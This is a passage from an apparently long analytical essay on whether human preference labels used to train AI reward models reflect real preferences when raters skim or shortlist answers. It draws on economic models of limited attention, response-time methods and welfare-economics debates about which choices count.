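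The program's 64% accuracy allows a rough estimate of how often workers considered one answer alone. Suppose the records identified every such case and the program could only guess on the rest. These cases would then make up 28% of labels, because 28% plus half of the remaining 72% is 64%. The true share could be higher if the webcam missed many of these cases, and it probably missed some. It could also be lower, because liking an answer and then reading on produces the same kind of accuracy. The estimate is therefore only weak evidence that most labels involve some comparison.

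Chang and colleagues also found that an answer's position affected how workers read it. They read the left answer faster than the right one, and looked at the upper middle of the left answer but the opening words of the right. In separate tasks that showed one answer at a time, workers preferred the current answer to the previous one in the conversation 70% of the time. This may partly reflect a bias towards the answer on screen, but the two answers responded to different questions, and the later one could have been better because the worker had learned what to ask.

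### Reading time and fatigue

Time is easier to record than gaze, and recent figures suggest that many raters spend long enough to read both answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to say which of two long answers was better, after the researchers removed outliers. A fuller version of the task, in which annotators also marked passages they liked and disliked in both answers, took 455 seconds. The researchers think the difference is small because a plain comparison already requires careful reading. That seems plausible, since annotators in the fuller version certainly looked at both answers, and found almost five passages to dislike in each on average.

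The seven story readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* varied widely in speed, with median times between 108 and 418 seconds per pair. A pair held 800 to 1,200 words, and at a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 1,000 words take a little over four minutes. The slowest reader had time to read both stories and reread parts. The fastest spent less than two minutes on a typical pair, including the time needed to make six separate judgements, so that person must have read unusually quickly or skimmed. The total time doesn't show whether they skimmed both stories equally or neglected one.

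Readers in the same study kept a steady pace throughout, which is the closest thing to a test of fatigue among these studies. The test is weak because tired readers can keep up their pace by reading less carefully, and 60 pairs are few compared with what a professional annotator labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a rater's condition, including stress and attention, could shift labels systematically. If these changes are independent and centre on a stable preference, they average out. If many raters work under the same strain, collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift. They propose a way to audit this hypothesis but present no data from raters. They also note that preference datasets may include timestamps but usually omit time on task, breaks and workload, so outsiders can't check whether raters' condition affected the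 labels.

A cap on lapses can be right on average but too low for tired raters. Suppose raters consider only the more prominent answer 10% of the time when fresh and 50% when tired, and half of all labels come from tired raters. A developer who measured the average, 30%, would have the right cap for the dataset as a whole, but labels from the end of a shift would reveal nothing unless the share were above 50%. If difficult prompts tend to arrive late in the day, the error would mostly affect those prompts.

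### Comparisons that leave little trace

Even a rater who considers both answers may not have much of a preference to reveal. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowdworkers compare pairs of AI answers and explain some of their choices. On four of each worker's 20 trials, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer the worker had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. The workers did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Many praised the answer they had rejected. One worker chose a response about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it got the facts wrong.

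This result doesn't show that workers had left an answer unread. If anything, a worker who had read only their chosen answer should have been surprised to see unfamiliar text in its place, whereas one who had read both would recognise the substitute and might let it pass. Some explanations also drew on the answer the worker had originally picked, so those workers had retained something of their first judgement. And 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch, at least when Wu asked them afterwards, so some who said nothing at the time had noticed something.

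The experiment casts doubt on the stable ranking that every model in this section assumes. Wu argues that people often construct a preference while answering the question, and that wording and layout affect the outcome. In an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu cites, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Considering every option did not help, because the options did not differ. An attention floor guarantees that raters compare the answers before choosing, but their choice may still depend on something other than the comparison.

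Most pairs of AI answers differ in ways that matter, and the worry is greatest for pairs that hardly differ. Wu's workers agreed with the existing labels on their pairs only 56% of the time. For such close pairs, it may be wrong to look for a hidden preference.

### Answers that raters half read

The models also treat an answer as either considered or not, but a rater can read part of an answer. Chang and colleagues found that workers' focus on the early part of an answer was strongest when the answer was long. A rater who reads only the first third of two long answers and picks the better opening has, in one sense, considered both. That rater meets the minimum of two considered answers, and their labels may be perfectly consistent.

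Those labels reveal a preference between openings. Suppose A starts with a crisp summary and ends with a wrong dosage, while B starts clumsily and gets the dosage right. A rater who reads only the openings records A, but would prefer B after reading both to the end. Because the rater looked at both answers, a check for only that would pass this label. Economists can usually ignore this problem when the options are as short as a payment plan with three numbers.

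For long answers, then, the floor has to mean that the rater saw the parts of both answers that would have changed their mind. There is reasonably good evidence that raters look at both answers, at least when they know they are being recorded, but much weaker evidence that they read far enough to reach the wrong dosage. That evidence probably gets weaker as answers get longer, since a rater with the same patience reads a smaller part of each.

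## The view that shortlisting can be measured and corrected for

Economists who study markets often assume that buyers overlook some products, and they have developed ways to estimate how often. If these methods carry over to labelling, developers can estimate how often raters overlook each answer and adjust the scores accordingly, so they don't need raters who read everything. This requires more data than ordinary pairwise labels provide, and an assumption about what does and doesn't affect attention.

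### Better answers that raters miss

The usual starting point is a model by Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*. A chooser notices each option with a fixed probability, whatever else is on the menu, and picks the best of the options they notice. Someone who notices nothing ends up with a default, such as leaving the shop empty-handed. If γ(x) is the probability of noticing x, then:

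P(x chosen) = γ(x) × the product of (1 − γ(y)) over every y in the menu that ranks above x

In other words, the chooser picks x if they notice it and miss everything better.

Suppose raters compare A and B and may answer "neither". Every rater would prefer A after reading both, but they notice A only 30% of the time and B 90% of the time. They choose A whenever they notice it, so A gets 30% of the responses. They choose B when they notice it and miss A, which happens 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. In the remaining 7% of cases, they notice neither option and answer "neither". A reward model trained on the choices between A and B would score B 0.74 higher than A (the natural logarithm of 63/30), although every rater would prefer A after reading both.

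The same shares also fit the opposite ranking. Perhaps B is the better answer and raters notice it 63% of the time, while they notice A 81% of the time. A then wins only when raters notice it and miss B, and 0.81 × 0.37 is again 30%. To find out which explanation is right, a developer can show each answer alone and let raters accept or decline it:

| Task and response | If A is better (A noticed 30%, B 90%) | If B is better (A noticed 81%, B 63%) |
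|---|---|---|
| Pair: A chosen | 30% | 30% |
| Pair: B chosen | 63% | 63% |
| Pair: neither | 7% | 7% |
| A alone: accepted | 30% | 81% |
| B alone: accepted | 90% | 63% |

If A is better, adding B doesn't make raters choose A less often, because a rater who notices A always picks it. Raters therefore accept A 30% of the time with or without B, while their acceptance of B falls from 90% when it is offered alone to 63% when it is paired with A. Manzini and Mariotti prove that such comparisons across all menus reveal the full ranking and every option's chance of being noticed.

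Under the attention-filter model, removing B from a pair didn't help because the rater then had to pick A. Here the rater can decline A, so the developer can compare the rater's response to A alone with their choice between A and B.

The test assumes that raters notice A equally often in both tasks, which is a strong assumption for text because raters must split the same few minutes between two answers on one screen. A rater with only A to read might notice it 60% of the time instead of 30%. B's acceptance rate would also rise when it appeared alone, but the model allows only one of the two answers to be accepted more often when the other is removed. The developer would at least learn that the model was wrong, but not which answer was better. Manzini and Mariotti show that if the chance of noticing an answer can vary freely from menu to menu, any set of choice shares fits every possible ranking.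 They defend fixed chances partly with a study of shoppers, in which noticing one brand had little to do with noticing another. But reading an answer may take minutes, far longer than a shopper needs to take in a brand name.

### Using the "neither" responses

A developer can also estimate attention without single-answer tasks, from how often raters say "neither" in pairs. This requires at least three answers. Suppose raters notice a third answer, C, half the time. They then miss both answers in 7% of A–B tasks, 35% of A–C tasks and 5% of B–C tasks. The chance of noticing A is:

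γ(A) = 1 − √(neither in A–B × neither in A–C ÷ neither in B–C) = 1 − √(0.07 × 0.35 ÷ 0.05) = 0.3

The formula works because B's and C's chances of going unnoticed cancel out, leaving the square of A's chance of going unnoticed. The same calculation gives 90% for B. Since A's share of the A–B pair equals A's chance of being noticed, while B's share is lower than B's chance of being noticed, A must be the better answer.

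When few raters say "neither", small changes in the data can shift the estimate substantially. If the B–C figure were 4% instead of 5%, the estimate for A would drop from 30% to 22%. Developers also tend to discard "neither" responses, as NVIDIA did. NVIDIA's annotators had presumably read both answers before choosing "neither", whereas the formula requires data on how often they noticed neither answer.

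The model also explains how people with a stable ranking can produce votes that go in a circle. In an example from Manzini and Mariotti, the chooser ranks A first, B second and C third, but notices them 44%, 50% and 90% of the time. A then beats B by 44% to 28%, B beats C by 50% to 45%, and C beats A by 50% to 44%. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this circle. It arises because the chooser notices the worst option most and the best one least.

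### When raters have to choose

Most protocols require raters to choose one of the answers. Manzini and Mariotti suggest adapting the model by letting a chooser who notices neither answer look again until they notice at least one. In the example, A's share becomes 30/93, or 32%, and B's becomes 68%. These shares are also consistent with either ranking of A and B.

Horan (2018), in *Random Consideration and Choice*, proves that the ranking and the attention probabilities can be recovered without any "neither" responses, provided people choose from menus of three as well as pairs. Suppose raters again notice C half the time, and that C is better than B but worse than A. Adding C to the forced pair changes the shares as follows:

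| Menu | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 32% | 68% | – | 0.48 |
| A, B, C | 31% | 33% | 36% | 0.95 |

Adding C doubles the odds of A over B, because C takes its votes almost entirely from B. Raters who notice A choose it over C anyway. In this model, an added option changes the odds between two others only if it ranks between them, and the change favours the better one. The ranking from best to worst must therefore be A, C, B. The size of the change also gives γ(C), the chance that a rater notices C. Since 1 − γ(C) = 0.48 ÷ 0.95, or about one half, γ(C) is also about one half. The chances of noticing A and B then follow from their odds against C.

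Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding C would leave the odds of A over B unchanged, so a change in the odds is evidence against that model, but it is weaker evidence for random attention. Suppose half of raters like A best, the other half like B best, all of them read everything, and C is a near copy of B. Half of B's votes would then go to C, and the odds of A over B would double too. A careful analyst could detect this case, because adding B to a menu of A and C would also double the odds of A over C, and under Horan's model only one of the three pairs' odds can change.

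Other models are harder to rule out. Horan notes that in a rival model of consideration by Echenique and colleagues, the same change in odds generally implies the opposite ranking, with B best and A worst. A developer who applied Horan's correction without first testing his model might reverse an accurate ranking.

### Answers that raters read and reject

All these calculations treat a low acceptance rate as a sign that raters overlooked the answer, but raters may have read it and thought it was poor. Manzini and Mariotti concede that choices can't distinguish the two cases. Their formula also describes someone who notices every option but is "in the mood" for each only some of the time, and prefers the default to any option they aren't in the mood for.

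The difference determines whether the correction is right in the A–B example. If raters overlook A 70% of the time, A is the better answer and the correction rightly moves it to the top. But if they read A and find it unacceptable 70% of the time, they have a reason to choose B over A in 63% of cases and A over B in only 30%. A reward model that scores B higher then fairly summarises their judgements, and the correction would introduce an error. The solvent rule in the candle-wax example belongs to this second case, because the rater sees the answer and deliberately rejects it.

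Manzini and Mariotti suggest a way to tell the cases apart using evidence other than choices. If a waiter brings the wrong dish and it ranks above the one ordered, a diner who had overlooked it on the menu will be pleased, but one who wasn't in the mood for it will be annoyed. A developer could similarly show raters the answer they didn't choose and record their reactions. But Wu's workers seldom objected even when the page presented a rejected answer as their own choice, so raters' reactions may be too weak to use.

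Asking raters a factual question about A before they decide might work better. If acceptance of A then rose from 30% to 90%, most of the earlier refusals must have come from people who hadn't read it. If acceptance stayed near 30%, the raters who refused A had probably read it and disliked it.

### Changing attention without changing value

Economists often separate attention from taste by finding something that affects only attention. *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry* (Goeree, 2008) uses advertising. About 200 new computers were released each year in the late 1990s, and few buyers can have known about them all. In Goeree's model, advertising, a computer's age and the buyer's characteristics determine whether the buyer knows about it, while price, processor speed and other features, but not advertising, determine how much the buyer likes it.

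With this correction, Goeree estimated that typical prices in 1998 included a markup of 19%, compared with 5% under a model in which buyers know every product. Firms can charge more when their customers know of few alternatives, so assuming full information makes the market look more competitive than it is. However, nobody observed what buyers knew, so the 19% estimate depends on the assumption about advertising.

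For raters, the obvious thing to vary is where an answer appears on the screen. Suppose A is the better answer, and moving B to a worse position reduces B's chance of being noticed from 90% to 60% without affecting A's. B's share then falls from 63% to 42%, while A's stays at 30%. If B were the better answer, the same fall in B's share would mean that more raters missed it and picked A instead, so A's share would rise from 30% to 47%. The developer can tell the two cases apart by checking whether A's share changes.

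Developers can randomise the position of every answer, which gives them an advantage over Goeree. Firms choose which computers to advertise, and may favour those they expect to sell well, so she needed further statistical adjustments to avoid overstating the effect of advertising.

The method fails if position also changes how much raters like an answer. This is quite likely for text, because the first answer a rater reads may set the standard for the second. The shoppers who favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings can hardly have done so because they overlooked a better pair, since all four were the same. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) raise the same doubt about advertising, which may persuade consumers as well as inform them.

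Another problem is that moving B down the screen usually moves A up, so the change affects both answers, whereas Goeree assumes that buyers learn nothing about other computers from an advertisement for one. A developer could avoid moving either answer by hiding one behind a "read more" button, although raters might take the button as a hint that the answer matters less.

### Uneven responses to the same change

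Abaluck and Adams-Prassl developed a method that doesn't require anything to affect attention alone. It relies on the fact that, in standard choice models with full attention, raising A's price by a dollar sends as many buyers to B as raising B's price by a dollar sends to A. If the two numbers differ, some buyers aren't considering every option.

Many insurance customers, for example, keep their current plan without looking at others. A $100 rise in its price may prompt them to shop around, but they won't notice a $100 cut to a rival plan. A customer who considered every plan would respond equally to a $100 rise in the current plan and a $100 cut in all the others.

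The same idea could work with two AI answers. Suppose raters always read the left answer, L, and sometimes read the right one, R, which gets 40% of the votes. A small mistake added to L moves 9 percentage points of the vote to R, while an equally bad mistake added to R moves only 5 points to L. In the version of the model with a default option:

proportional rise in the chance of considering both = (9 − 5) ÷ 40 = 10%

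The 4-point difference arises because the mistake in L makes more raters look at R, so it gives only the change in attention. To get the level of attention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone considers the alternatives when the default is bad enough, and then add up the changes from that point. The assumption seems reasonable for answers, since a rater who finds gibberish on the left will surely look at the right.

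They tested the method on 149 Yale students, who made 7,450 choices among goods from the university bookshop. For each choice, the computer showed a random selection from ten goods at random prices, and was more likely to show a good when its price was high. They then analysed the choices as if they did not know which goods had been on the screen.

A model that assumed students had seen all ten goods gave a price effect of −0.05, because expensive goods appeared more often and therefore sold well. Two statistical techniques for correcting this gave −0.20 and −0.16. An analysis that used the goods actually shown gave −0.17, which means that an extra dollar reduced the odds of choosing a good by about 16%, compared with the 5% implied by the uncorrected estimate.

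This is impressive, but the computer chose the goods by the same rule that the method assumes, with each good appearing independently of the others. The experiment shows that the method can recover people's tastes when attention follows that rule, but it doesn't test whether people's own attention follows it.

For text, the first difficulty is finding something that works like a price. A dollar increase is the same size for any product, and the method assumes that buyers mind it equally for each. But a wrong date might ruin a history answer and matter little in a rival answer that mentions the date only in passing. Raters would then respond unevenly to the error even if they had all read both answers.

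The method can also miss inattention completely. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl point out that responses remain symmetric when attention doesn't depend on the features that change. Suppose 40% of raters read only the shorter answer, whatever it contains. A mistake in either answer affects only the 60% who read both, so it shifts choices by the same amount whichever answer contains it. An analyst who took symmetric responses as proof of full attention would wrongly conclude that every rater had read both answers.

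### Estimating preferences and attention together

In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) collected choices from every possible menu and estimated tastes and attention together. In their online experiment, 2,135 people made 12,297 choices. Participants had to solve a small puzzle to understand each option, but could avoid the effort by taking a default that was worse than the alternatives. Each person faced the same menu at three levels of difficulty. Their tastes should not have changed between levels, so any change in their choices should have come from attention.

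A model that assumed full attention and varied tastes fitted both the easy tasks and the hard tasks when the researchers analysed them separately. But the estimated tastes differed between the two, although the same people were choosing from the same options. Someone with data from only the hard tasks would have had no reason to doubt the model, and would have got people's preferences wrong.

The researchers could not reject a model called logit attention, in which noticing one option can make noticing another more or less likely. The model fitted choices at all three difficulty levels with a single set of tastes. They estimated that 24% of people in the hard tasks, 17% in the medium tasks and 4% in the easy tasks chose something other than their favourite because they had not considered every option.

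Manzini and Mariotti's model, which assumes independent chances, did worse, even after the researchers allowed people's tastes to differ. The data ruled it out at low and medium difficulty, but not at high difficulty. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cite an early version of this experiment as evidence for independent chances, but the 2019 version only partly supports that assumption.

Aguiar and colleagues separate tastes from attention by assuming that what people like is unrelated to what they notice. This assumption could easily fail for text. Raters who enjoy long, careful answers are probably more likely to finish reading them than raters who want a quick reply. An analyst who treated the people who finish a long answer as typical would then overestimate how much everyone else would like it.

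Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, drop this assumption. They require only that the mix of tastes is the same for every menu and that attention meets the main condition of the random attention model. Tastes and attention can otherwise be related in any way. As a result, the analyst usually gets a range of possible preferences instead of one answer.

### Reading records

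Abaluck and Adams-Prassl advise against treating eye-tracking records as a direct measure of which options people considered. A person can look at an option without weighing it, or weigh it after a glance too short to register. They suggest using the records as one more input when estimating the probability that a person considered an option.

For labelling, this means estimating how much each extra second of gaze or line scrolled raises the chance that the rater considered the answer. The gaze and mouse records that Chang and colleagues collected could be used for this. But if raters read on partly because they already like an answer, an analyst who treats reading purely as a cause of attention will overcorrect.

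### Faster choices and stronger preferences

Response times are much cheaper to collect than gaze data, and several recent methods use them in reward modelling. Most build on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. Evidence builds up faster when one option is much better, so strong preferences produce quick choices.

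*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the average speed at which evidence builds up equal to the difference between the two answers' scores. With the thresholds used there, the model gives the following results, in arbitrary units of time:

| Score gap | A's share | Average time | (A's share − B's share) ÷ average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
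| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 | 4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 | 8 |

The shares are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that the drift-diffusion model reduces to this model when we ignore time. The last column is always twice the score gap. The shares for gaps of 4 and 5 are both close to 100%, so they are hard to tell apart, but the times still differ.

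Response times are most useful when raters disagree. Suppose 70 raters favour A by a gap of 1 and 30 favour B by a gap of 4. A wins 52% of the votes, but the average gap favours B by 0.5. We can't see this from the labels alone, but the 30 decide about twice as fast as the 70. If we work out the last column for each group and then average over all 100 raters, we get the correct average gap. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* sets out to estimate this kind of average. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a system given only labels from a new kind of rater can't always work out that rater's scores, and that response times remove this limitation.

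But these models assume the rater weighs both answers. A rater who reads only one finishes early, and the method treats the speed as evidence of a strong preference. Suppose two answers are equally long and equally good, and skipping one halves the time. In the table, half the time of an undecided rater corresponds to a gap of about 4, so the method would treat labels from raters who made no comparison as evidence of near-certainty. A plain Bradley–Terry fit would at least give those labels no more weight than the others.

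Even with careful raters, reading time makes response times hard to interpret. An extended version of the drift-diffusion model separates out "non-decision time", which people spend taking in the options before they weigh them. For long answers this is probably most of the total, so the raw response time may reflect length more than preference. Subtracting an estimate of reading time would help if we knew how much each rater had read, but we were trying to use response times to find that out.

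*ResponseRank* acknowledges that the link between speed and strength of preference is complicated. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) partly addresses this with a training objective designed so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the scores. But skipping an answer is not a small error, because it reverses the meaning of a quick choice. Response times seem more useful for spotting raters who can't have read both answers than for measuring how strongly they preferred one.

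### A good fit without preferences

A model that allows for inattention will often fit choices better than one that doesn't, but the better fit may be little evidence about preferences. Kashaev and Aguiar prove that if attention can vary freely, a model with a fixed mix of tastes fits any choice data. For example, we can suppose that everyone considers exactly one option, and that each option's chance of being considered equals its share of the choices. The model then fits perfectly, whatever people's preferences are.

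Testing the model on new labels for the same pairs doesn't solve this. In the A–B example, the explanation in which A is better, the one in which B is better, and a model with no preferences all predict 30%, 63% and 7%. A developer who compared how well they predicted the next thousand labels couldn't tell which was right, and might reasonably keep the simplest.

Kashaev and Aguiar's two conditions together rule out some data, but their example of choices that violate them includes menus of three. With pairs alone, the conditions rule out nothing, because they also allow for raters who consider only one answer in each pair but every answer in larger menus. An estimate of attention from forced pairs therefore comes entirely from the analyst's further assumptions, unless the developer also varies the answers or their presentation, or records something besides the choice.

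## Which preferences count as welfare

Even if a developer works out how a rater ranks the answers, the developer still needs a reason to think that a higher-ranked answer is better for anyone. Economists usually assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) discusses this view alongside two rivals. One holds that welfare consists of mental states such as pleasure, and the other that it consists of goods such as health and friendship, which benefit people whether or not they prefer them. Economists who accept the preference view still disagree about which preferences count when a person's choices conflict or when the person overlooked something.

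### Judging by choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel made the most cautious proposal in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Under their rule, y is better than x only if the person never chooses x when y is available, and sometimes chooses y when x is available. The rule requires no theory of how people choose, but the analyst must list the circumstances that might sway a choice without mattering to welfare, such as the order of the options. The choices must agree across all of these circumstances. For example, B is better than A if a rater picks B whichever answer is on the left, but the two are unranked if the rater always picks the answer on the left.

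Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, explains that this approach is appealing because it needs only a record of choices and respects them as the person's own. Ferreira quotes Bernheim and Rangel's claim that "choices provide appropriate guidance because they are choices". Nobody can use the approach to replace a person's judgement with a theory about their psychology. When choices are consistent, it gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

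More data can make the rule less useful, as Rubinstein and Salant (2012) point out in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*. If a rater picks A over B 99 times and B over A once, the rule leaves the pair unranked. But preference datasets often have only one label for a pair. No other label can contradict it, so the rule would accept it even if the rater read only one answer.

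Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst delete suspect choices before applying their rule, using other evidence that the person wasn't paying attention or misused information. How well the rule works when raters shortlist depends largely on whether such evidence exists.

### A better answer on the second screen

Masatlioglu and colleagues built an example in which the cautious rule gets a preference backwards. In their version, a shopper visits only the first of two supermarket aisles. The example works equally well with a rater who reads only the first of two screens and picks the best answer there. After reading everything, this rater would rank four answers T, X, Z, Y, from best to worst. The software lays them out as follows:

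- Each screen holds at most two answers, and X and Y are too long to share one.
- Y and Z go on the first screen whenever they are available.
- T goes on the first screen only if there is still room after the other answers have been placed.

Four of the possible menus are enough to show the problem:

| Answers available | First screen | Rater's pick |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y | Y | Y |
| X, Y, Z, T | Y, Z | Z |
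| X, Z, T | X, Z | X |
| X, T | X, T | T |

Suppose a rater would prefer answer X to answer Y, but X never appears on the first screen when Y is available. The rater then never picks X from a menu that includes Y, and picks Y when the two are the only answers. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore wrongly ranks Y above X. Collecting more choices can't correct the error while the layout stays the same.

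Choice reversals correctly show that the rater prefers X to Y. Removing Y from the full menu changes the pick from Z to X, so the rater prefers Z to Y. Removing Z as well changes the pick from X to T, so the rater prefers X to Z, and therefore to Y. These inferences are valid because removing an answer from the second screen never changes the first screen, which means the rater is using an attention filter. But the reversals don't show where T, the rater's favourite, belongs in the ranking. With only pairwise labels, the developer would see just a label favouring Y over X.

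Defenders of the cautious rule can fairly reply that an analyst should take account of it when someone believes they are choosing from a different menu. Bernheim and Rangel had already written this in 2007, as Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who knows which answers were on the first screen can treat them as the menu. The last three rows then show Z beating Y, X beating Z and T beating X, which together give the rater's complete ranking, including the place of T, which the choice reversals could not determine. But if there is no record of what the rater saw, the cautious rule makes a mistake that someone applying it could not detect from the choices alone.

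### Modelling the mistakes

Rubinstein and Salant prefer to state a theory of how choices go wrong and then work backwards. They assume that each person has a welfare ordering, a ranking that reflects what is good for them, and that irrelevant circumstances distort it. A distortion function, D, gives all the rankings that someone with a particular welfare ordering might display. An analyst who has seen several rankings from one person looks for a welfare ordering that could have produced them all:

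every displayed ranking must belong to D(welfare ordering)

If no ordering passes this test, the analyst rejects that theory of the distortion. A person might rank three political parties in the order Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. If errors can only swap parties that are adjacent in the person's welfare ordering, that ordering must be Centre, Left, Right.

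Their Scenario III is more surprising. Recast for labelling, it has a rater rank four answers on two days:

- Monday: C, B, A, D
- Friday: D, B, A, C

The rater puts B above A both times, so the cautious rule ranks B above A. But suppose that anyone who makes a large mistake also makes the smaller ones inside it. If the welfare ordering is x, y, z and a rater puts z above x, they must then report z, y, x. Under this assumption, A must be better than B.

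To see why, suppose instead that B is better than A, and consider where D could be:

- If D were above both, Monday's ranking would contain a large mistake, because it puts A above D. The rater should then also have put A above B, but didn't.
- If D were below both, Friday's ranking would contain a large mistake, because it puts D above B. Again, the rater should have put A above B, but didn't.

So D must lie between B and A. The same argument with the days exchanged puts C between them too, which leaves only two orderings. If the ordering is B, D, C, A, then D should be between C and B in Monday's ranking, since C is above B there, but D is last in that ranking. If the ordering is B, C, D, A, then C should be between D and B in Friday's ranking, since D is above B there, but C is last in that ranking. Neither ordering works, so B can't be better than A.

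Only the orderings C, A, B, D and D, A, B, C fit. Under either one, the rater reversed the whole ranking on one day and swapped only A and B on the other.

The result depends heavily on what kind of mistake we assume the rater makes. Rubinstein and Salant also study satisficing, where a person considers options in a fixed order and takes the first that is good enough, or the best one if none is. Suppose the two rankings summarise which answers the rater would pick from various menus, always shown in the order C, B, A, D. On Monday every answer was good enough, so the rater always took the first one shown. On Friday only D was good enough, so the rater took D if it was available and otherwise the best of the rest. Satisficing then explains both rankings perfectly, but only if the welfare ordering is D, B, A, C, which puts B above A.

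Two theories of the rater's mistakes therefore fit the same data but lead to different conclusions about which answer is better. The data rule out some other theories, including the one in which only neighbouring answers can swap. To choose between the remaining two, a developer would need to know how the rater went through the answers. Rubinstein and Salant present the large-mistake assumption as an observer's conjecture, so Scenario III shows that the cautious rule can fail, but not how often.

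### Is there a true preference to find?

A distortion function is useful only if there is an undistorted ranking behind the choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), doubt that such a ranking exists. They argue that economists who try to correct people's choices imagine a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that stops the agent from getting what it wants. These economists use psychology to explain the errors the shell causes, but take the inner agent's rationality for granted.

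Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes how Sugden developed the objection in a 2018 book. People in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at eye level. Sugden explains this by suggesting that the food's position draws attention to some features at the expense of others. This explains why someone takes cake when cake is at eye level and fruit when fruit is, without assuming a hidden ranking of the two.

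Even a perfect reasoner might have no such ranking. Someone who wants a snack to be cheap, healthy and tasty may have no exact rate at which they would trade one quality for another. A rater may also want answers to be both brief and complete without having a settled view of how much extra reading a fuller answer is worth. If this rater picks whichever of the two answers comes first, they are not necessarily making a mistake.

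Sugden concludes that economists should rank menus instead of options, and count people as better off when options are added to their menu and none are removed. This criterion might favour showing users several answers. But it doesn't score individual answers, so a developer couldn't use it to train a reward model.

Thoma accepts much of the criticism but still thinks options can be ranked. In her view, people's desires about features of the options, such as taste or cost, matter most, and people often form a preference from these desires only when they have to choose. She uses this idea to defend Bernheim and Rangel's rule without assuming an inner rational agent. If someone picks B in every circumstance, B probably serves their desires better overall. If their choice depends on the circumstances, their desires may not determine which option is better, and the analyst should leave the options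 unranked.

Thoma's account works well for choices that vary, but shortlisting can also make choices consistent. The two-screen rater would pick Y over X every time, yet still prefer X after reading both. Thoma can accommodate this case only by treating the choice as a mistake, so she needs a way to identify mistakes.

### When shortlisting is a mistake

Thoma adopts a test from a 2016 paper by Bernheim. On this test, a choice is a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with the information available to them, and they would otherwise have chosen something else. In her example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie without knowing that it is sweet and contains no meat. Thoma wants a high burden of proof for overriding a choice, because an economist who wrongly overrides one replaces the person's judgement with their own.

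In the candle-wax example, the rater never scrolled down to answer D. Under Bernheim's test, choosing A was a mistake if the rater assumed that D was no better than the others but would have picked D after reading it. If the rater would still have picked A, the choice was not a mistake, and the label A over D is correct by luck.

The test is harder to apply if the rater assumed nothing about D and stopped at an answer that was good enough. Shoppers often do this sensibly, accepting a slightly worse product to save an hour of searching. Masatlioglu and colleagues grant that inattention may itself reflect a person's preferences. But they think a policymaker who wants to count it as part of welfare needs a more concrete account of how the person decides what to consider.

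Answer C, which mentioned lighter fluid, is different because the rater knew what was wrong with it and would reject it again after a full reading. This shortlisting rule reflects a value, and a developer who changed the label because C never got a full comparison would override that value. A rule about length could reflect a value or not, depending on the rater's reason. A rater may drop the longer answer because users are busy or because the rater's shift is nearly over.

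Ferreira proposes judging welfare by "confirmed choices", which are those people say they would want themselves to make again at the time of the evaluation. In his example, Norah chooses an apple for next week but takes a Snickers bar when the day comes. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the two snacks unranked, while an analyst who trusts only deliberate choices would probably favour the apple. Ferreira would ask Norah about the Snickers, and if she confirmed that choice, he would count it as better for her.

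What people say they would choose often differs from what they would want themselves to choose. Ferreira cites a 2012 study by Benjamin and colleagues, who gave 929 people hypothetical decisions, such as one between a job with more sleep and a job with more pay. They asked each person the first question and then the second. The two answers differed in 28% of 7,302 cases.

A developer could similarly show raters an answer they had skipped and ask whether they would skip it again. Raters could then decide whether the shortlisting was a mistake. Ferreira concedes that such self-reports can be dishonest or depend on the wording of the question. As Wu's experiment suggests, many raters might also confirm any choice presented as theirs. Their confirmation would be stronger evidence if they had to read the skipped answer first and got no reminder of their original pick.

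### Value judgements behind the inference

Ferreira lets the chooser decide what counts, but someone still has to choose that method over the others. Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that no way of inferring welfare from behaviour can both rank options and stay neutral about what people ought to care about. The analyst has to decide, among other things, what counts as a separate alternative, what rule people use to choose, and how preferences relate to experience.

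Bernheim and Rangel's approach already involves a decision of this kind. A developer who treats an answer's friendly tone as relevant, but its position on the screen as irrelevant, has decided that tone, unlike position, can make an answer better. Most people would agree, but the labels alone don't establish it. The developer must make a similar decision about flattery, on which people are less likely to agree.

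Kolmar adds that people often have no experience of the options they are judging. A rater who has never removed wax from a table can read two sets of instructions to the end and compare them without knowing what following either would be like.

Some of the gaps in the inference are still factual. A developer can find out whether a rater scrolled down to D. That might show which theory of the rater's mistakes is right, but it would not settle whether a friendly tone should count in an answer's favour. Kolmar's argument is therefore a good reason to be open about value judgements, but a weaker reason to give up on measuring attention.

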